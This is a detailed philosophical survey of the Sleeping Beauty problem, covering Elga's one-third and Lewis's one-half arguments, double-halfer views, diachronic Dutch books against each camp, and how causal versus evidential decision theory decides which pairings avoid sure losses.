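# The Sleeping Beauty problem, 2000 to 2020: credences, betting and decision theory

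## What is the Sleeping Beauty problem, and why did Elga and Lewis disagree?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about probability and belief. Researchers put a woman, Beauty, to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug erases her memory of each waking, so she cannot tell a second waking from a first. When she wakes, how strongly should she believe that the coin landed heads? One camp answers 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. The other answers 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

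Philosophers took up the puzzle after Adam Elga argued for 1/3 in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000) and David Lewis replied in defence of 1/2 in 2001. It began as a question about belief, but within a few years people were trying to settle it with bets. That raised the question of how Beauty ought to choose between bets, which brought the puzzle into decision theory and eventually into work on artificial agents.

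### The experiment

Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday knowing all the rules. The researchers wake her briefly on Monday, then give her the drug and send her back to sleep. They wake her again on Tuesday if the coin lands tails, but let her sleep through the day if it lands heads.

| Coin | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Beauty wakes (H1) | Beauty sleeps |
| Tails | Beauty wakes (T1) | Beauty wakes (T2) |

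On waking, she knows that she is in H1, T1 or T2 but cannot tell which. Elga stipulates that the drug resets her beliefs to what they were just before the experiment. Such a drug need not be possible, as long as Beauty believes in it.

Robert Stalnaker gave the problem its name after learning of similar examples in unpublished work by his fellow philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In 1997 the economists Piccione and Rubinstein included a version in a paper on decision-makers who forget. They derived both answers and said they had no firm view on which was right. In the same volume of that journal, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Forgetful Passenger*, described a car passenger who cannot tell two junctions apart. His probability of reaching a particular destination is 1/4 at the start and 1/3 at the first junction, although he knew all along that he would get to that junction.

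A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Most credences concern what the world is like, but Beauty is also unsure where she is in it. T1 and T2 belong to the same possible world, with the same coin and the same two wakings, and differ only in what day it is for her. In an everyday example from the philosopher John Perry, a professor believes all morning that a meeting starts at noon, but gets up from his chair only when he comes to believe that it starts *now*. Lewis used *centred worlds* to represent beliefs of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* says a centred world is most easily thought of as a possible world together with a time and an individual in it. "Today is Monday" can therefore be true at one centred world and false at another, even when the underlying world is the same.

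The usual rule for changing credences on new evidence is *conditionalization*. Someone who learns E and nothing else should set their new credence in a claim equal to their old credence in that claim given E. For example, someone who gives 1/6 to a die showing three, and then learns that the number is odd, should move to 1/3. The rule works poorly for beliefs about the time because it never removes a certainty. A person certain at nine o'clock that it is nine would have to remain certain of that at 9:01. Wolfgang Schwarz, who has worked on a replacement, calls plain conditionalization "clearly inadequate" for self-locating beliefs. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about how much of the rule to keep.

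### Elga's argument for 1/3

Elga imagines that Beauty learns an extra fact on waking, works out what she should believe given that fact, and reasons back to what she should believe without it.

Suppose someone tells Beauty that the coin landed tails. She then knows that she is in T1 or T2, which feel exactly alike and share every ordinary fact about the world. Elga holds that even a highly restricted principle of indifference requires her to give them equal credence. Principles of indifference, which spread credence evenly over possibilities that one has no reason to rank, are controversial, but Elga needs one only for positions within a single world that nobody could tell apart from the inside. Beauty's credence in T1 after the news should equal her earlier credence in T1 given T1-or-T2, and likewise for T2, so P(T1) = P(T2) before the news as well.

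The researchers need the result of the coin toss only when they decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, so they could toss the coin before or after the Monday waking, and her credence on waking should be the same either way. Suppose they toss it on Monday night, and Beauty knows this. If someone tells her on waking that it is Monday, she knows she is in H1 or T1, and her credence in H1 is now her credence that a fair coin that hasn't been tossed yet will land heads. Elga says this credence must be 1/2, even though the result determines whether she will be woken again. So P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2, and therefore P(H1) = P(T1).

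All three credences are therefore equal, and since they sum to 1, each is 1/3. Beauty is in H1 if and only if the coin lands heads, so her credence in heads is 1/3.

Elga's argument does not rely on counting wakings over many runs of the experiment, which he mentions only when he introduces the rival answers. He also notes that the lottery-ticket analysis in Aumann and colleagues would give 1/3 for Beauty too, but that it depends on betting and his argument does not. It is sensible to avoid both approaches. A third of the wakings follow heads, but the coin lands heads in half of the experiments, so a halfer (someone who thinks the answer is 1/2) can reply that we should count experiments. If Beauty bets at every waking, she bets twice when the coin lands tails, and it is far from obvious that the odds she should accept then reveal what she believes.

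Beauty's change of mind does look strange. Her credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday and is 1/3 on Monday, yet she knew on Sunday that she would wake on Monday, and she is given the drug only after that waking. Elga agrees that she has received no new information, by which he means evidence that rules out some possible world. He explains the change by arguing that her position in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday she might have been unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02, but her credence in heads was 1/2 either way. When she wakes, her credence in heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday. Her overall credence in heads must be an average of these two values, weighted by her credence in each day. Since her credence that it is Monday is 2/3, her credence in heads is 1/3.

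This puts Elga in conflict with Bas van Fraassen's *Reflection* principle. In the heavily qualified form Elga uses, the principle is that anyone who is certain she will have credence x in a claim tomorrow, with no new information and no cognitive mishap in between, ought to have credence x in it today. On Sunday a thirder (someone who holds that the answer is 1/3) is certain that she will have credence 1/3 in heads on Monday, but her current credence is 1/2. Elga concludes that the principle is false.

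Silvia Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, offers a less drastic response by pointing to a known exception to Reflection. One need not defer to a future self who will not know that the future time has arrived, if finding out would change her credence. When Beauty wakes, she does not know that it is Monday, and learning it would move her credence in heads from 1/3 back to 1/2. On this reading, the thirder needs to give up only a careless version of Reflection.

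### Lewis's argument for 1/2

Lewis had asked what happens to decision theory if we replace possible worlds with centred ones, and had answered "Not much." Elga quoted this answer and disagreed with it. In his reply, Lewis still accepted most of Elga's argument. He agreed that Beauty is in one of three situations, that P(T1) = P(T2), and that she should conditionalize if someone tells her it is Monday.

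Lewis argued that only new relevant evidence should change a credence. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2. When she wakes, she learns that she is in H1 (heads, Monday), T1 (tails, Monday) or T2 (tails, Tuesday). Lewis considered this irrelevant to how the coin fell because she already knew she would wake either way. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2, which is her credence in H1, and the other half divides equally between T1 and T2, giving 1/4 each.

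The trouble comes with the next piece of news. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, T2 drops out, and conditionalization gives

P(H1 | H1 or T1) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3.

So Beauty, sitting awake on Monday with the coin still untossed, is to believe to degree 2/3 that a fair coin will land heads.

Lewis knew how odd this looks, and he defended it with his own account of chance. Normally, a person who knows the chance of an event should match her credence to it. The exception is when she has evidence about the outcome that is not just evidence about its chance. For example, if a reliable crystal ball shows the coin lying heads up tomorrow, its owner should not keep her credence at 1/2 merely because the coin is fair. Lewis claimed that "it is Monday" gives Beauty this sort of evidence about the future, because she learns from it that she is not now in the Tuesday waking, which happens only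 if the coin lands tails. Her credence therefore no longer has to match the known chance.

This is unsatisfying. A crystal ball is useful because what it shows depends on how the coin lands. But Beauty wakes on Monday however the coin lands, as Milano objects, and the researchers could announce the day in the same words whether heads or tails follows. A defender can reply that Beauty, unlike an onlooker with a calendar, had some credence in T2 and must redistribute that credence when T2 is ruled out. This is correct given Lewis's credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, but those are the credences in dispute.

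A little algebra shows how narrow the disagreement is. Let x be Beauty's credence in heads on waking. Both men split the remainder equally, so T1 has (1 − x)/2, and both conditionalize on Monday. Her credence in heads after the news is then

x / (x + (1 − x)/2) = 2x / (1 + x).

Lewis holds that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, which means it should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. Elga holds that it should be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, which means it should be 1/3 when she wakes. Each rejects only one premise of the other's argument. Lewis denies that the known chance of the coming toss settles what Beauty should think once she knows that it is Monday. Elga denies that Beauty must keep her Sunday credence on waking just because she has learned nothing new about the coin.

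Reflection is at least as awkward for Lewis. Suppose Beauty knows on Sunday that the researchers will tell her the day during the Monday waking. Her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday, but she is certain that it will be 2/3 once they tell her. She will have received no new information in Elga's sense, because "It is Monday" rules out no possible world. Lewis cannot use Milano's defence either, because Beauty will know what day it is by then. A bookmaker can exploit the difference between her two credences to guarantee her a loss. The thirder has no such problem at that moment, because her credence is back at 1/2.

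### The double-halfer

An obvious reaction is that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes and stay at 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday. People who hold this view are called *double-halfers*.

| Position | H1 | T1 | T2 | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder (Elga) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Halfer (Lewis) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| Double-halfer | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

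The formula above shows that the last row is impossible for anyone who splits tails evenly and then conditionalizes in the ordinary way, so the double-halfer has to change the updating rule. Meacham (2008) defends one such change. Beauty first sets her credences in ordinary possible worlds, changing them only when she learns something that rules worlds out. She then divides each world's share among the places where she might be in it. Learning that it is Monday rules out no world, so heads and tails keep 1/2 each, and the whole tails half goes to T1. Nick Bostrom's hybrid model arrives at the same pair of halves in a different way.

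Meacham prefers this account for two reasons. It captures the continuity of our beliefs over time better than Elga's or Lewis's, and its counterintuitive consequences are less bad than Elga's and no worse than Lewis's. Cian Dorr's *A challenge for halfers* raises a difficulty for it. In Dorr's example, Beauty's room has a skylight, and each day the weather is in one of n equally likely states, independent of the other day's weather and of the coin. When she wakes and sees drizzle, she learns something about the world that she did not know on Sunday, that she wakes at least once to drizzle. This is more likely if she wakes twice than if she wakes once. If she conditionalizes her Sunday credences on it, her credence in heads becomes n/(3n − 1). This is 1/2 with one possible state of the weather, 2/5 with two and about 0.34 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as n grows.

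Real wakings always differ in some detail, such as traffic noise or hunger. A double-halfer who updates in this way is therefore nearly a thirder in any realistic case, and can answer 1/2 only if Beauty is certain that her two wakings would be identical. Dorr strengthens the objection with a case in which Beauty wakes in complete sensory deprivation and opens her eyes a moment later. Her credence is 1/2 while her eyes are shut, but she already knows that whatever she sees will justify lowering it, so it would be absurd if she had to look first.

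This is less of a problem for Lewis's position. If Beauty starts with credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the three situations and treats the drizzle as news about *today's* weather, it is equally likely in all three, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The skylight case challenges the idea that she can deal with evidence about which world is actual first and consider what day it is afterwards. Dorr concludes that some evidence is irreducibly about where one is.

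### Later arguments for 1/3

Philosophers still disagreed after twenty years of debate. In PhilPapers' *Survey questions* for its 2020 poll of professional philosophers, the Sleeping Beauty item offers one-half and one-third as answers. Of the roughly 430 respondents, 119 (27.7%) accepted or leaned toward one-third, and 80 (18.6%) one-half. The other 229 (53.4%) gave some other response, excluding anyone who skipped the question or did not know it well enough. Thirders have a larger lead in the published literature, where they hold most of the positions, according to Lennart Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026).

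In a paper in the 2022 volume of *Erkenntnis*, Milano tries to derive the answer 1/3 from standard Bayesian reasoning. Milano's argument adds a fourth possibility, the empty box in the table, in which the coin lands heads and Beauty is asleep on Tuesday. Let α be the prior probability that today is Monday, given heads. Conditionalizing on "Beauty is awake today" gives a credence in heads of α/(1 + α). If both days are equally likely, α is 1/2 and the answer is 1/3. Waking then gives Beauty new information, because its prior probability was 3/4. Lewis's 1/2 requires α = 1, which gives the fourth possibility zero probability. So on Milano's account the camps differ only in their priors, and Lewis's prior implies that Beauty is certain to be awake if it is Tuesday, whereas the rules of the experiment make the probability 1/2.

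The argument's weak point is whether Beauty actually holds these priors. One objection is that she can never observe herself asleep. Milano replies that a traveller who buys insurance gives some probability to dying in a crash, even though the traveller could never learn that this had happened. Another objection is that on Sunday Beauty is not wondering whether it is Monday or Tuesday. Milano responds by treating the priors as conditional on its being one of those two days. This is coherent, but a halfer may still feel that Beauty has been given opinions she never held.

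In a June 2026 preprint, Ackermans describes a moment when Beauty could have credences about the coin and the day before she is woken. Suppose that early on both mornings, before any waking, she has a lucid dream in which she can reason. She has no new evidence about the coin, so by Lewis's own principle her credence in heads is 1/2. But she doesn't know which day it is, so she must give some of that credence to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, in which case she won't be woken. When the researchers do wake her, she can rule out that possibility but none of the tails possibilities, so conditionalizing takes her credence in heads below 1/2. If the days are equally likely and independent of the coin, her credence in heads-and-Monday is 1/4 in the dream, and her credence in heads on waking is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

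A halfer can object that the original Beauty does not dream, but this commits the halfer to saying that a dream with no information about the coin changes what Beauty should believe about the coin. Ackermans concedes that somebody could defend this view by judging updating rules on how accurate they make Beauty's later credences, as Schwarz did when he defended Lewis's position in 2025. However, Schwarz's rule is sensitive to details that nobody had thought important. By Ackermans's calculation, it gives 1/2 if the researchers erase Monday's memory only after tails, 1/3 if they erase it whatever the coin does, as in Lewis's version, and 3/7 if they also erase Tuesday's, as in Elga's. Ackermans repairs the rule so that it gives 1/2 in all three versions, but finds that the repaired rule gives about 0.42 once Beauty also cares how accurate she will be after learning the day.

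As Ackermans says, none of this refutes the double-halfer. The argument depends on Beauty conditionalizing on the fact that she is being woken today, and that fact rules out no possible world.

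## Can bets show which answer is right?

In the debate over updating, each camp rejected a principle that the other found obvious. Bets seemed to offer a more neutral test. If one of the two credences would lead Beauty to accept bets that are bound to lose her money, that looks like a reason to reject that credence.

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent when the bookmaker offers it, that together guarantee her a loss. Suppose a man has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. He will pay 6 dollars for a ticket that returns 10 if it rains, and another 6 for a ticket that returns 10 if it stays dry. He has then spent 12 and will collect 10 whatever the weather. The Dutch book matters even if he never meets a bookmaker, because it shows that he values the same bets inconsistently. Together the two tickets are worth 10 dollars, yet he values them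 at 12 when he considers them one at a time.

A Dutch book is *diachronic* if the bookmaker offers the bets at different times, as he must with Beauty. Some people distrust diachronic books because a person can change their mind without contradicting themselves. But Beauty knows on Sunday what her credence will be when she wakes, so if a bookmaker can profit from the change, she at least needs to explain it.

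### What the bookmaker may know

A bookmaker seems able to guarantee that a thirder loses money. On Sunday he sells her, for 15, a ticket that returns 30 if the coin lands heads. When she wakes on Monday, he sells her, for 20, a ticket that returns 30 if it lands tails. She considers both prices fair, because her credence in heads is 1/2 on Sunday (1/2 × 30 = 15) and her credence in tails is 2/3 when she wakes (2/3 × 30 = 20). If the coin lands heads, she gains 15 on the Sunday ticket and loses 20 on the Monday one. If it lands tails, she loses 15 on the first and gains 10 on the second, so she loses 5 in either case.

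Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, pointed out that this leaves out Tuesday. After tails, Beauty wakes again with the same credences and would buy the same ticket again. If the bookmaker sells it to her on both days, she finishes 5 ahead after tails. To guarantee his profit, he has to offer the ticket only on Monday, which means using information that Beauty lacks. If she knows he calls only on Mondays, she can work out the day from his arrival. Her credence in heads then goes back to 1/2, so the ticket is worth 15 to her and she will not pay 20 for it.

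Briggs (2010), in *Putting a Value on Beauty*, states the rule against hidden information a little differently. A bookmaker could deceive an agent without knowing it, so Briggs asks whether she would still accept the bets if she understood how he was going to offer them. For example, a customer with credence 1/2 in rain will pay 5 for a ticket that returns 10 if it rains, or 5 for one that returns 10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her rain tickets only before dry days, and dry tickets only before wet ones, will always win. She is mistaken about the bookmaker's habits, but her credence in rain may be sensible.

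The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a rival book against thirders with the same prices, and Briggs rejects it on the same ground, taking the waking bet to be offered only on Monday. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern 2004) describes a slightly different bet. The bookmaker offers the tails ticket at every waking but settles once, at the end, so after tails Beauty pays 20 once and collects 30 once even if she accepted twice. The bookmaker hides nothing from her. But if she is going to accept at the other waking anyway, accepting now gains her nothing after tails and still costs her 20 after heads. Whether she should take the bet therefore depends on whether she sees herself as deciding for one waking or for both.

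Halpern is cautious about what any such game measures, and thinks it unclear which game fits the question about Beauty's credence. If she wins a dollar each time she guesses the coin correctly, always guessing tails earns her a dollar per experiment on average and always guessing heads earns her half that, even if she is sure that heads and tails are equally likely. If she can win only one dollar per experiment, the two guesses are equally good.

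### A book against halfers

Hitchcock then built his own book that follows the rule. His bookmaker sleeps and wakes when Beauty does, and remembers no earlier waking. He cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, so he has to offer the same bet every time. On Sunday he sells Beauty, for 15, a ticket that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. At every waking he sells her, for 10, a ticket that returns 20 if it landed heads. A halfer considers both prices fair.

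| Coin | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −15 | +10 | none | −5 |
| Tails | +15 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

An agent is indifferent to a fair bet, so she could turn it down. Bookmakers in this literature therefore sweeten each bet by a few cents to make her prefer to accept it, and her sure loss is still very nearly 5. The figures here omit the sweeteners.

A thirder avoids the sure loss because she won't pay 10 for the waking ticket, which she values at only 1/3 × 20, or about 6.67. Changing the stakes doesn't help the bookmaker. She will risk x on heads at each waking only if she stands to win at least 2x. If her Sunday bet loses y after heads and gains y after tails, her totals are 2x − y after heads and y − 2x after tails. One is the negative of the other, so they cannot both be losses.

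That proof comes from Bradley and Leitgeb (2006), two critics of the argument, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*. They agree that Beauty should bet as if her credence in heads were 1/3, but deny that it should be 1/3. In one of their examples, a bookmaker tosses a fair coin out of sight and offers a gambler an even-money bet on heads. If the coin landed heads, someone has swapped all the banknotes for perfect forgeries; otherwise they are real. The gambler knows this but can't tell the notes apart. His credence in heads should stay at 1/2, but he should still refuse the bet, because he can lose real money and can win only forgeries. They argue that Beauty's Tuesday bet is similar, because she is offered it only if she is going to lose it.

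The gambler's bet differs from Beauty's because its real stakes depend on the coin. At each waking, the ticket in front of Beauty gains 10 if the coin landed heads and loses 10 if it landed tails, which is a fair bet at a credence of 1/2. Bradley and Leitgeb get a negative value by adding the Monday bet to the Tuesday bet, although she has been asked about only one. Perhaps she should add them, but explaining why takes a theory of choice.

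Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Sleeping Beauty*, also found this criticism unconvincing, but they had serious doubts about Hitchcock's book and offered a simpler one. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, describes it as one bet on Sunday and one on Monday, aimed at Lewis's claim that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. For example, on Sunday the bookmaker could sell her a ticket for 15 that returns 30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday, after the researchers have told her the day, he sells her a ticket for 20 that returns 30 if the coin lands heads. She loses 15 and gains 10 after heads, and gains 15 and loses 20 after tails, so she again loses 5 either way.

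This argument is cleaner because Beauty knows what day it is and the bookmaker makes the same two offers however the coin lands. Draper and Pust present their book as a case for 1/3, but it doesn't work against a double-halfer. Her credence in heads is 1/2 both times, so she values the Monday ticket at 15 and refuses to pay 20. The book gives Lewis's followers a reason to change their view, but they could become double-halfers instead of thirders.

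### Deciding for one waking or for both

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) judges it by how good an outcome the agent should expect, given that she has done it. The two usually agree, but they disagree about Newcomb's problem. A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always get the million. CDT recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is already in the closed box.

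Beauty stands in much the same relation to her other waking. She can't influence what she does then, but she will have the same evidence and the same habits of mind, so she can be practically certain that she will make the same choice. Arntzenius (2002), in *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty*, had noticed two years before Hitchcock's paper that this gives the halfer a way out. An EDT halfer treats accepting now as accepting at both wakings if the coin landed tails. She values the waking bet at

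1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5

and refuses it. The bookmaker has sold her a fair bet on Sunday and nothing else.

A CDT halfer cannot reason in this way. Let q be her probability that, if there is another waking, she accepts the bet then. Accepting now is worth

1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × (−10 − 10q) = −5q

and refusing now is worth 1/2 × (−10q), which is also −5q. What she does at the other waking adds the same amount to both sides, so the sweetener decides and she accepts, whatever q is. If she is certain that she always chooses alike, q is 1, and she accepts while fully expecting to lose 5. Briggs concludes from these two calculations that Hitchcock's book works only against halfers who follow CDT.

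Schwarz (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, denies that even they have done anything irrational. He imagines a player and her clone, who each receive a box. A fair coin has decided whether both boxes contain 60 or both are empty. If the player opens her box, she gets the 60 or, if it is empty, pays 40. She also pays 40 if her clone opens an empty box. Whatever the clone does, the player does better by 10 on average if she opens her box, so under CDT she should open it. The clone reasons the same way, and each of them can expect to lose 10. If each also takes a favourable side bet, which costs 65 and returns 140 if the boxes are empty, each is certain to lose 5. Nobody's credence about the coin is wrong. The players do badly because their partners think as they do. With the side bet, a CDT player whose partner left the box shut would make 15 on average.

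Schwarz treats both this case and Beauty's as Newcomb problems. When a reader objected that Beauty, unlike a clone, cares about her other self's money, Schwarz replied that this makes no difference as long as the payoffs are the same, and the reader accepted that they are. The example seriously weakens Hitchcock's argument. A player who somehow came to believe to degree 1/3 that the boxes were full would leave hers shut and avoid the loss, but nobody would say that this made 1/3 the right credence. The example gives less support to the claim that Beauty's credence should be 1/2, because there are two clones however the coin lands, whereas tails gives Beauty an extra waking, and thirders think this difference is what should affect her credence. Schwarz's defence also doesn't extend to Draper and Pust's Dutch book, in which there is no second waking to bet at. This is awkward for Schwarz, who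 later defended Lewis's view.

Zhang (2026), a more recent halfer, gives up CDT instead. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* argues that CDT suits cases like Newcomb's problem, where the thing one cannot change is already in the past, whereas Beauty's Tuesday choice has not happened yet if today is Monday. But CDT evaluates acts by what they cause, and the drug prevents anything Beauty decides on Monday from influencing her on Tuesday. Zhang also suggests that a CDT halfer who foresees the loss would refuse to take part in the experiment. That may be wise, but it doesn't help her choose once she is in it. In another argument, Zhang imagines a hundred wakings after tails, so that the CDT halfer's losses add up while the EDT halfer refuses the bets. A CDT thirder would refuse them as well, however, so it is hard to blame the losses on CDT alone. And Zhang accepts Lewis's 2/3 for a Beauty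 who learns that it is Monday after a Sunday toss, which leaves her open to Draper and Pust's bookmaker under either decision theory.

All these calculations assume that Beauty wants to maximise her expected money. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, thinks that this is the mistake. If she could stake any fraction of her wealth at even odds, on Sunday and at each waking, an expected-money maximiser would put everything on tails every time. She would end with eight times her wealth after tails and nothing after heads, and if she kept repeating the experiment she would eventually go bankrupt. Abramowitz has her maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth instead. If she stakes a fraction b on tails at each waking, then over one heads experiment and one tails experiment her wealth grows by a factor of

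(1 − b)(1 + b)²

which is largest when b = 1/3. The Kelly criterion, a standard rule for sizing bets to maximise growth, tells a bettor at even odds to stake p − (1 − p), where p is her probability of winning. A stake of 1/3 corresponds to p = 2/3, so Beauty bets like a thirder. Abramowitz also proves that no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a thirder who accepts only bets that raise her growth rate, and gives an example of one against a halfer who follows the same policy.

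The stake is right, but the inference to her credence assumes that she sizes each bet as though it were the only one. An EDT halfer takes staking b now to mean staking b at both tails wakings. Maximising growth amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, so she chooses b to maximise

1/2 × log(1 − b) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + b)

and this also peaks at b = 1/3. Changing what Beauty wants from her money does not get rid of the choice between CDT and EDT.

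EDT is no help to the thirder, as Briggs showed with a further book. On Sunday the bookmaker offers a bet that gains 15 if the coin lands heads and loses 15 if it lands tails. At every waking he offers one that loses 20 if it landed heads and gains 5 if it landed tails. Beauty's total is 15 − 20 = −5 after heads and −15 + 5 + 5 = −5 after tails. An EDT thirder values the waking bet at

1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × (5 + 5) = 0

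and, with the sweetener, accepts it. She has counted the extra tails waking twice, once in raising her credence in tails and again in doubling what she stands to win. A CDT thirder counts only the 5 she can win now, values the bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 5, or about −3.33, and refuses. Halpern's waking bet, with its single settlement, comes to the same totals of −20 after heads and +10 after tails. His book therefore works against an EDT thirder after all, and without hiding anything from her.

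Briggs generalises these results and gives a proof that CDT thirders and EDT halfers are safe from Dutch books. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, later challenged the claim about EDT halfers. In the table, the "heads bet" is Hitchcock's waking bet (+10 after heads, −10 after tails), and the "tails bet" is the waking bet from Briggs's Dutch book (−20 after heads, +5 after tails). The figures give the value of accepting each bet relative to refusing it, before any sweetener.

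| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Accepts the heads bet (0); refuses the tails bet (−7.50) | Refuses the heads bet (−3.33); refuses the tails bet (−3.33) |
| EDT | Refuses the heads bet (−5); refuses the tails bet (−5) | Refuses the heads bet (−10); accepts the tails bet (0) |

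## Is there a pairing of credence and decision theory that avoids every sure loss?

The CDT thirder and the EDT halfer refuse both bets in the table. They would also agree about any other bet that a bookmaker offered at every waking, and the proof that they are safe from a sure loss depends on this agreement. To state this agreement, Briggs (2009) turns each camp's answer into a general rule in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, a thesis whose third chapter is an earlier version of *Putting a Value on Beauty*.

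Both rules start from C(W), the credence Beauty would have in a possible world W based on her evidence about the world if she ignored the question of where she is in it. N(W) is the number of wakings in W that, for all she knows, could be the present one.

Halfer Rule: P(W) = C(W)

Thirder Rule: P(W) = C(W)N(W) / Σ C(V)N(V)

The sum runs over every world V that she has not ruled out. When Beauty wakes, C is 1/2 for both heads and tails, while N is 1 for heads and 2 for tails. The Thirder Rule therefore gives heads (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3. If she then learns that it is Monday, N is 1 in both worlds and the two rules agree on 1/2. The Halfer Rule therefore generalizes the double-halfer's position, not Lewis's, which moves to 2/3. Briggs welcomes this result because Draper and Pust give a Dutch book against anyone who makes that move.

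### Same bets, different reasons

Suppose a bookmaker offers a bet at every waking, and each acceptance gains Beauty X(W) in world W (a loss if X is negative). The CDT thirder considers only the bet in front of her, but N has already raised her credence in worlds with many wakings. The EDT halfer leaves her credences at C(W), but takes accepting now to mean accepting N(W) times, so she multiplies the payoff by N instead. Both accept when

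Σ C(W) × N(W) × X(W) > 0.

The thirder also divides by a positive number, which cannot turn a gain into a loss. In Beauty's case that number is 3/2, so the EDT halfer's −5 in the table is one and a half times the CDT thirder's −3.33. A CDT halfer leaves N out, and an EDT thirder includes it twice.

The proof of safety compares Beauty with an imaginary bettor who has the credences C, updates them by conditionalization and bets only once in each world. Whenever Beauty accepts a bet that pays X at each of N wakings, the imaginary bettor is offered a single bet that pays N × X. The imaginary bettor accepts under exactly the same condition as Beauty and ends up with the same money in every world. Paul Teller had proved in 1973 that no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against a bettor like this, so none can make one against Beauty. When a bet pays the same across several worlds, Briggs uses the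 expected number of wakings in place of N.

The proof assumes that Beauty will bet the same way at any two wakings she cannot tell apart. It also assumes that accepting a bet gives her no evidence about the coin and causes no gain or loss beyond the bet's payoff.

Briggs finds the same two pairings when credences are scored by the square of their distance from the truth. The Thirder Rule minimises the expected total of these errors over all the wakings in a world, which Briggs thinks a causal decision theorist should care about. The Halfer Rule minimises their expected average, which suits an evidential decision theorist.

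### An irrelevant piece of paper

In Technicolor Beauty, a variant by the philosopher Michael Titelbaum, a friend of Beauty's rolls a die while the researchers toss the coin. If the roll is odd, he leaves a red piece of paper in her room on Monday and a blue one on Tuesday. If it is even, he swaps the colours. Beauty knows the plan, and she wakes and sees a red piece of paper.

Seeing red paper rules out one world, even though red was as likely after heads as after tails, and as likely on Monday as on Tuesday. If the coin landed heads and the roll was even, she sees only blue paper. The three remaining worlds, heads-odd, tails-odd and tails-even, began with probability 1/4 each, and each contains exactly one waking with red paper. Both rules therefore now give heads 1/3. Under the Thirder Rule, her credence in heads was already 1/3 before she saw the paper, whereas under the Halfer Rule it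 falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Blue paper would have had the same effect.

The case resembles Dorr's skylight, except that the two papers never match, so the credence falls all the way to 1/3. Stalnaker pointed out to Briggs that Beauty doesn't need a friend, because she could take a coin to bed and toss it ten times whenever she wakes. Two wakings would produce the same sequence only about once in a thousand times, so the Halfer Rule would put her credence in heads at about 0.3334.

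Briggs counts this against halfing because a good rule should be *stable*. Once a description of the possible worlds includes everything relevant to the coin, adding irrelevant detail should not change the answer. Ordinary conditionalization passes this test: someone who learns that a coin is fair ends up with the same credence in heads whether or not we record that her informant had a pleasant baritone voice. The Thirder Rule passes too. A world with twice as many wakings is twice as likely to contain a given passing experience, and the rule has already allowed for the extra wakings. Since the Halfer Rule goes with EDT, Briggs takes its instability as a reason, though perhaps a weak one, for preferring CDT. (The chapter's introduction states this preference the other way round, but the argument supports only CDT.)

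Zhang rejects the Technicolor argument, claiming that it treats overlapping events as disjoint. Seeing red and seeing blue do overlap after tails, when Beauty sees both. But Briggs's calculation uses the four combinations of coin and die, which cannot overlap.

Another halfer, John Pittard, thinks that halfers should look for a version of their view that keeps the credence in heads at 1/2. One way is to treat the present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world. Red paper is then certain in heads-odd but has a probability of 1/2 in each tails world, so the credence in heads remains (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/2. But "it is Monday" is also certain after heads and has a probability of 1/2 after tails, so updating on it in the same way raises the credence in heads to 2/3. This halfer therefore agrees with Lewis again and is exposed to Draper and Pust's bookmaker.

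The stability of the thirder's answer can itself look suspicious. In White (2006), *The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, a device operates once after heads and twice after tails, and each time it has chance c of waking Beauty. She wakes at least once with probability c after heads and 2c − c² after tails, so the Halfer Rule gives heads a credence of 1/(3 − c). This is near 1/3 when c is near 0, 0.4 at c = 1/2, and 1/2 at c = 1. The Thirder Rule gives 1/3 throughout. White challenges thirders to explain why the device's reliability makes no difference. They can answer that two effects cancel: as c rises, waking at all becomes weaker evidence for tails, but the tails worlds in which she wakes contain more wakings on average. Halfers will not accept the second effect as evidence, so this explains the thirder's answer but gives halfers little reason to adopt it.

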